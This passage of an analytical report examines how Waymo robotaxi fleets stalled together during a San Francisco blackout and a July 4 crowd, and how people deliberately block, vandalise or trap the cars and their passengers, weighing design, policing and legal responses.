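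The effects on emergency services are clearer. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

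Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because the software made a car wait in the road until somebody answered. Waymo wrote that it had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

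Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in help requests and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's product director, Chinmay Jain, told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a district no longer need to request help at unlit traffic lights. Company representatives would not tell the hearing how many cars there were per remote worker, or when that capacity would grow.

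### The Fourth of July jam

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to see fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A line of them blocked a road to a key roundabout. Waymo confirmed that some cars ran out of battery and needed towing, but did not confirm how many.

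The causes are less certain than in December because Waymo has not published a comparable account. Many people nearby reported losing phone service. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without a connection can't get help, and that even with a connection, a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Neither point establishes what stopped these cars.

Waymo's share of the blame for the jam is also unclear. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports Uber's figure that 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 pm. Uber competes with Waymo, and the figure doesn't show who caused the jam. More people had driven into the city than expected, and the city's transit agency apologised for its own failures. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

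### Why many copies fail together

When human drivers reach a traffic light that is out, some hesitate, some go and others turn onto another street to avoid it. Self-driving cars with the same policy tend to hesitate in the same circumstances. They also share maps, software updates, phone networks and a pool of remote workers, so a failure in any of these can make many cars fail at once.

Suppose 800 cars each need help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average, eight cars need help at once, and more than 20 almost never do, so 70 assistants look like plenty. If a blackout raises the share to 20%, 160 cars need help together. The company could not have predicted this from years of normal service, because it would have seen only unrelated failures.

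The law professor Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis in the outage were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. Wang describes a smaller case in which two Waymo cars appeared to have collided on a residential street and a third stopped behind them, closing the road.

Identical route choices can cause the same trouble. In the two-road example, suppose all 30 fleet cars check the traffic while only the 70 human drivers are on B. Each car calculates that B will take 42 minutes and chooses it, so the trip takes 60. One passenger leaving the fireworks told ABC7 that she saw "just a row of Waymos" and no ordinary cars. Shared routing software may have sent them there, or it may have been because so many people at the event had ordered one.

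Several remedies follow from these causes:

- **Plan for no answer.** A car should try to leave the traffic lane before it waits for help, and should have a safe way to continue if none comes. Smith argues that pausing in a live lane, where a human driver would not, shouldn't qualify as a fallback for a fully self-driving car.
- **Limit how many cars enter.** Before a large event, the company can cap the number of cars in the area, spread them over several exits and withdraw those with low batteries.
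- **Keep some independence.** A message to the whole fleet that the lights are out saves thousands of requests, but if it is wrong, every car makes the same mistake. Each car should still check the signal in front of it.
- **Rehearse the shared failure.** The company can simulate hundreds of cars that lose their connection or ask for help in the same minute, and measure how long the streets take to clear.

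San Francisco can't impose such requirements itself, because the state regulates robotaxis. In July 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for new standards. He wants proof that the cars can cope with large incidents, more information from Waymo, and a working manual override (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). His letter cites reports that the override, which lets first responders move a car, failed on July 4. Lurie did not ask for a ban at major events (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026), though Mandelman has urged state regulators to consider one.

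A ban would have kept the cars out of the Presidio on July 4, but it could not have prevented the December jam, because the power cut was unplanned. Smith told ABC7 that restrictions could help in the short term but can't be permanent, because hospital staff and night cleaners need to travel during big events too. A cap on the number of cars would keep some service running, with fewer cars to get stuck.

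## Handling deliberate obstruction and harassment

The Fourth of July jam was unintentional, but people also stop self-driving cars on purpose, as a joke, as a protest, or to damage the car or frighten its passengers. The rule that the car must never touch anyone protects pedestrians in ordinary encounters, but it also lets one person block the car for as long as they stand in front of it.

### Cones, fires and trapped passengers

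The attacks began while Waymo was still testing. Stern reports in *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* that police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded more than 20 incidents. People threw rocks at the cars, swerved towards them and punctured a tyre, and one person pointed a gun.

*Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a July 2023 protest by the activist group Safe Street Rebel, whose video showed that a traffic cone on the bonnet disables a robotaxi. *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (Schneier) quotes an account of how members got the idea. They saw a stopped car with a cone on it one night, tried it themselves, and suspected that the cone partly blocked the laser sensor on the roof. The group wanted to stop Waymo and Cruise from expanding, but California's regulator allowed the expansion that August.

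Some other San Francisco residents shared the protesters' irritation. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) collects their complaints. One resident had seen the cars stop at a green light while ambulances were trying to pass. Another had sat on a bus with more than 20 people behind an empty self-driving car.

Later attacks did more damage. On February 10, 2024, a crowd in San Francisco destroyed a Waymo car (Mollman, 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*). In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people in downtown Los Angeles spray-painted Waymo cars and set them on fire (L.A. Taco, 2025, *What Happens When a Waymo Gets Pulled Over in Los Angeles?*). Waymo suspended its service in the area.

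Other people have targeted the passengers. In autumn 2024, a man stepped in front of a Waymo at a red light on San Francisco's Mission Street and asked a passenger named Amina for her phone number, KQED reported. She says in The Autopian's *Creepy Video Shows Men Block Waymo Driverless Taxi To Harass Woman Inside* that he came back with a second man and they stood there for a few minutes. Even after they left, the car did not drive on until she had contacted support. AI Incident Database's *Incident 853* describes a similar case in which someone blocked a car's sensors at night. Support told the two passengers to stay inside, and the person left after a few minutes.

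In January 2026, a man tried to open the doors of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two others, and said he wanted to kill them. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), Waymo's support line told the passengers it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The attack lasted about six minutes. Bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him, and the car drove off once he had wandered far enough away.

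Barmann reported in July 2026 that two vandals had attacked a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson in the city's Marina district one night in May, shattering the windscreen in front of him. He was stuck for about ten minutes, unable to sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

In Denver, a man has been trapping Waymo cars since the service began there in September 2026. He stops a Toyota in front of a car, sets out cones around it and throws eggs. Waymo has counted at least 30 incidents and reported seven to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The Toyota belongs to a fleet that Lyft drivers can lease, so he may see Waymo as a competitor, but nobody has established his motive.

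Waymo told The Autopian in 2024 that such events were "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of trips a month. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company can work out a passenger's risk without a published count. Theft is so far mostly a hypothetical risk. Motherboard's *Why Self-Driving Cars Could Be a Dream Come True for Car Thieves* describes a hypothetical case in which gangs exploit a car's caution to herd it somewhere they can take it.

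### Why the earlier remedies fit badly

The earlier remedies deter people who want to go first, but not people who want to stop the car. Creeping along, as the punishing car tested by Cooper and colleagues did, would please them, and the car has no favour to withhold from someone standing against its bumper.

The only natural limit on obstruction is the obstructor's own time. A man who blocks a car with three passengers for six minutes loses six minutes himself and wastes eighteen minutes of other people's time, or more if traffic is waiting behind. Cones remove even that limit, because they keep blocking the car after the person who placed them has left. In the earlier formula for an adversary's payoff, the person's own delay then falls almost to zero, so even someone who enjoys the car's delay only slightly has a positive payoff.

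In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) call this "griefing", a term from online gaming for harassing other players by using the game's rules in ways its designers did not intend. They preferred it to "bullying" because some of the people they saw were only playing. A companion abstract reports ten cases of griefing over four years, from five disguised-driver studies in three countries.

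The paper offers design principles to counter griefing, but describes them as speculative and meant to start a discussion. Engineers should treat them as proposals, since ten incidents are too few to show which remedy works. Two of the team's judgements are more useful. The first is that any behaviour that delays the journey, even if friendly, can be a problem for the company and its customers. The second is that designers should plan for griefing now, because nobody knows how long it will take to die down.

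### What the car can do, and what a mistake costs

Brown explains that a self-driving car sorts what it sees into broad categories, so it classifies someone blocking the road on purpose as an ordinary pedestrian. Better signs of deliberate obstruction are that the person stays after the car has stopped and their way is clear, comes back after leaving, covers a sensor, or prompts a passenger to ask for help.

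Deliberate obstruction is so rare that most of even a good detector's alarms will be false. Suppose a fleet stops for pedestrians 100,000 times a day and ten of them are blocking it deliberately. A detector that catches 90% of those ten and misjudges one ordinary pedestrian in 1,000 raises nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Waiting 30 seconds before judging reduces the false alarms. If only 200 ordinary encounters and eight deliberate ones last that long, even a detector that catches 90% of the deliberate cases and misjudges one ordinary pedestrian in 20 raises about seven correct alarms and ten false ones. The people wrongly flagged may include someone who has collapsed or a worker directing traffic, so an alarm should never make the car less careful around the person.

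A car that learned to ignore suspicious traffic cones would sometimes ignore legitimate ones. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists an incident in which a vehicle drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

A car that stops a few metres further back can steer around whatever is in front of it. This doesn't help if two people block the car, or if one person blocks it and there is a queue behind. The extra gap also takes up road space even when nobody is obstructing the car. A 70-metre turning lane holds ten cars if human drivers take up seven metres each, but only seven cars if half of them leave five metres more. Leaving the extra gap only at night, or on streets with recent incidents, would take up much less space.

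**Reverse or reroute.** Backing away from someone standing in front of the car reduces the risk of hurting them. Reversing is far more dangerous when somebody is beside the car with a hand on the door. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. The accident forced Cruise off the roads. Reversing can also do damage behind the car. In November 2026, a Waymo stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego backed through a lowered crossing gate to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. No train hit the car and the damage to the gate was minor compared with a collision, but a cyclist could have been behind it.

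Even a safe retreat may fail, because anyone can keep up with a car that reverses at walking pace. Retreating is worthwhile only if the car can soon reach open road. Meanwhile, other cars can avoid the block for an hour. If the report was false, the detour will have delayed their riders by a minute or two. Amina suggested that Waymo avoid parts of the city altogether, but then the people who live there would lose the service.

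**Calling remote staff** does the least harm of any step when done by mistake. If each of the ten false alarms takes three minutes to check, the company loses half an hour of work a day. Staff can see whether the person is hurt, talk to the passengers and approve a way out. Harassed passengers need a separate line, because responses were slow during the December power cut, when hundreds of cars requested help at once. Staff also need permission to intervene, because Waymo's refusal to move Fulop's car protected the attacker at the passengers' expense.

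The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* argues that the public, rather than companies, should decide whether a car may endanger an attacker to protect its passengers, as the law of self-defence sometimes lets a human driver do. A remote worker watching through cameras would often misjudge the threat, so it seems wrong to let them make that decision before legislators have set a standard. But a rule against moving whenever anyone is nearby is stricter than necessary. The car could at least back away from a person in front when its sensors show that nobody is beside or behind it.

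The car can warn people who obstruct or harass it by sounding an alarm, or a remote worker can warn them through a loudspeaker. Passengers should also be able to trigger the alarm, as Watson wanted to. A false alarm humiliates someone who is just walking slowly, and it wakes the neighbours. Even a justified alarm may backfire, since a prankster might enjoy the noise and bystanders might side with the attacker, as they did in Fulop's case.

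The cars' cameras are already running, but someone has to decide who keeps the footage and who may see it. Watson asked Waymo for the recording of the attack, and the company refused. Cameras can also be used to watch customers. Landymore (2026), in *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle*, reports this happening to two riders who were handling a rifle. A company could keep footage for longer only after an alarm and delete it if staff find nothing wrong, so a false alarm would mean storing a stranger's face for some extra days.

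Staff can **call the police**, who may arrive too late to stop an attack, as they did in Fulop's case, but can still find the attacker. False alarms can do harm, though. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home from a party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. That crew was unavailable to anyone else while it responded, and armed officers who expect an attacker could hurt a passenger who is only confused. Staff should therefore look at and speak to the passengers before calling, but call at once if someone is breaking in or making threats.

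### What the law provides

Damaging a self-driving car is a crime, just like damaging any other car. In California, vandalism can be a felony if the damage reaches $400, and a broken windscreen or roof sensor easily costs that much. In August 2025, the San Francisco District Attorney charged Walker Reed Quinn with four counts (*Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025)). Prosecutors allege that he put a cone on one car's sensors, damaged two others within half an hour, and stamped on the windscreen of a fourth until it caved in, with a passenger inside the car. They also allege that he was on release at the time in other felony cases, one involving a Waymo. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man over an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood, and he faced possible vandalism charges (*LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026)).

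It is less clear whether stopping a car without damaging it is a crime. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Denver prosecutors declined to charge the man who trapped the cars. A spokesman said that because there was no damage, they did not believe he had committed a crime. Waymo had spent about $2,000 on cleaning. Colorado's laws against obstructing a road and tampering with property to cause inconvenience don't require damage, so the lack of damage alone doesn't seem to rule out a crime. Prosecutors are still collecting evidence and working with the city attorney to find a way to make him stop.

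In California, maliciously obstructing a person's movement on a street is a misdemeanour. That should cover trapping a passenger, but an empty car has no one in it to obstruct. Threatening to kill the passengers is a separate crime. Police may still treat the car as the only victim. They classed the attack on Watson's car as "malicious mischief", and Barmann reports that they could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. A passenger's access to evidence should not depend on whether the car's owner wants a prosecution.

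### Enforce, rebuild or give way

Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* sets out a city's wider choices: punish people who interfere with the cars, separate the cars from everyone else, accept the delays, or try to make interference shameful.

The case for enforcement is that danger used to keep people out of the road, and fines could now deter them without injuring anyone. Without fines, small delays would add up and slow buses and ambulances as well as robotaxis. But automatic fines would require the cars to identify people. If 1,000 cars each passed 2,000 pedestrians a day, a face-recognition system would scan two million faces to find perhaps ten obstructors. Changing Lanes predicts that no Western city would take the political risk.

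Enforcing jaywalking laws would also reverse a recent trend. Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have decriminalised jaywalking since 2020, largely because police were abusing their power to stop people for it. In California, officers may now stop a jaywalker only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. That danger becomes harder to show as self-driving cars brake more reliably.

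Rebuilding streets avoids the need to identify the people who obstruct the cars. Cities could give self-driving cars their own fenced lanes on main roads and let people and slow cars mix freely on the streets between them. However, this takes money and years of consultation, and the fences make walking worse for people who have never obstructed a car. It also would not have stopped the man in Denver, who arrived by road.

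Those who would accept the delays argue that children could cross in the middle of a block and old people would not have to hurry to beat the light. Pedestrians already have little reason to fear stepping out in front of the cars, and supporters see this as a benefit to protect. The strongest objection comes from people who can't wait, such as a parent racing to a nursery or a patient in an ambulance.

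Changing Lanes favours shame as a deterrent, as with smoking in restaurants, because neighbours may disapprove of someone who delays a nurse on the way to work. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, likewise argue that predictions of bullying overlook social disapproval, though the 36 people in their virtual-reality experiment did jaywalk more often in front of automated vehicles. Disapproval also works only if the crowd sides with the passengers, which it did not in Fulop's case.

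Crossing the road and trapping a car are separate problems, though people in this dispute often treat them as one. A city can leave pedestrians alone and still prosecute people who block a car deliberately, threaten its passengers or damage it. These cases are rare enough for police to investigate individually, using a passenger's report, a number plate or a few minutes of saved video, so they don't justify identifying everyone on the pavement.
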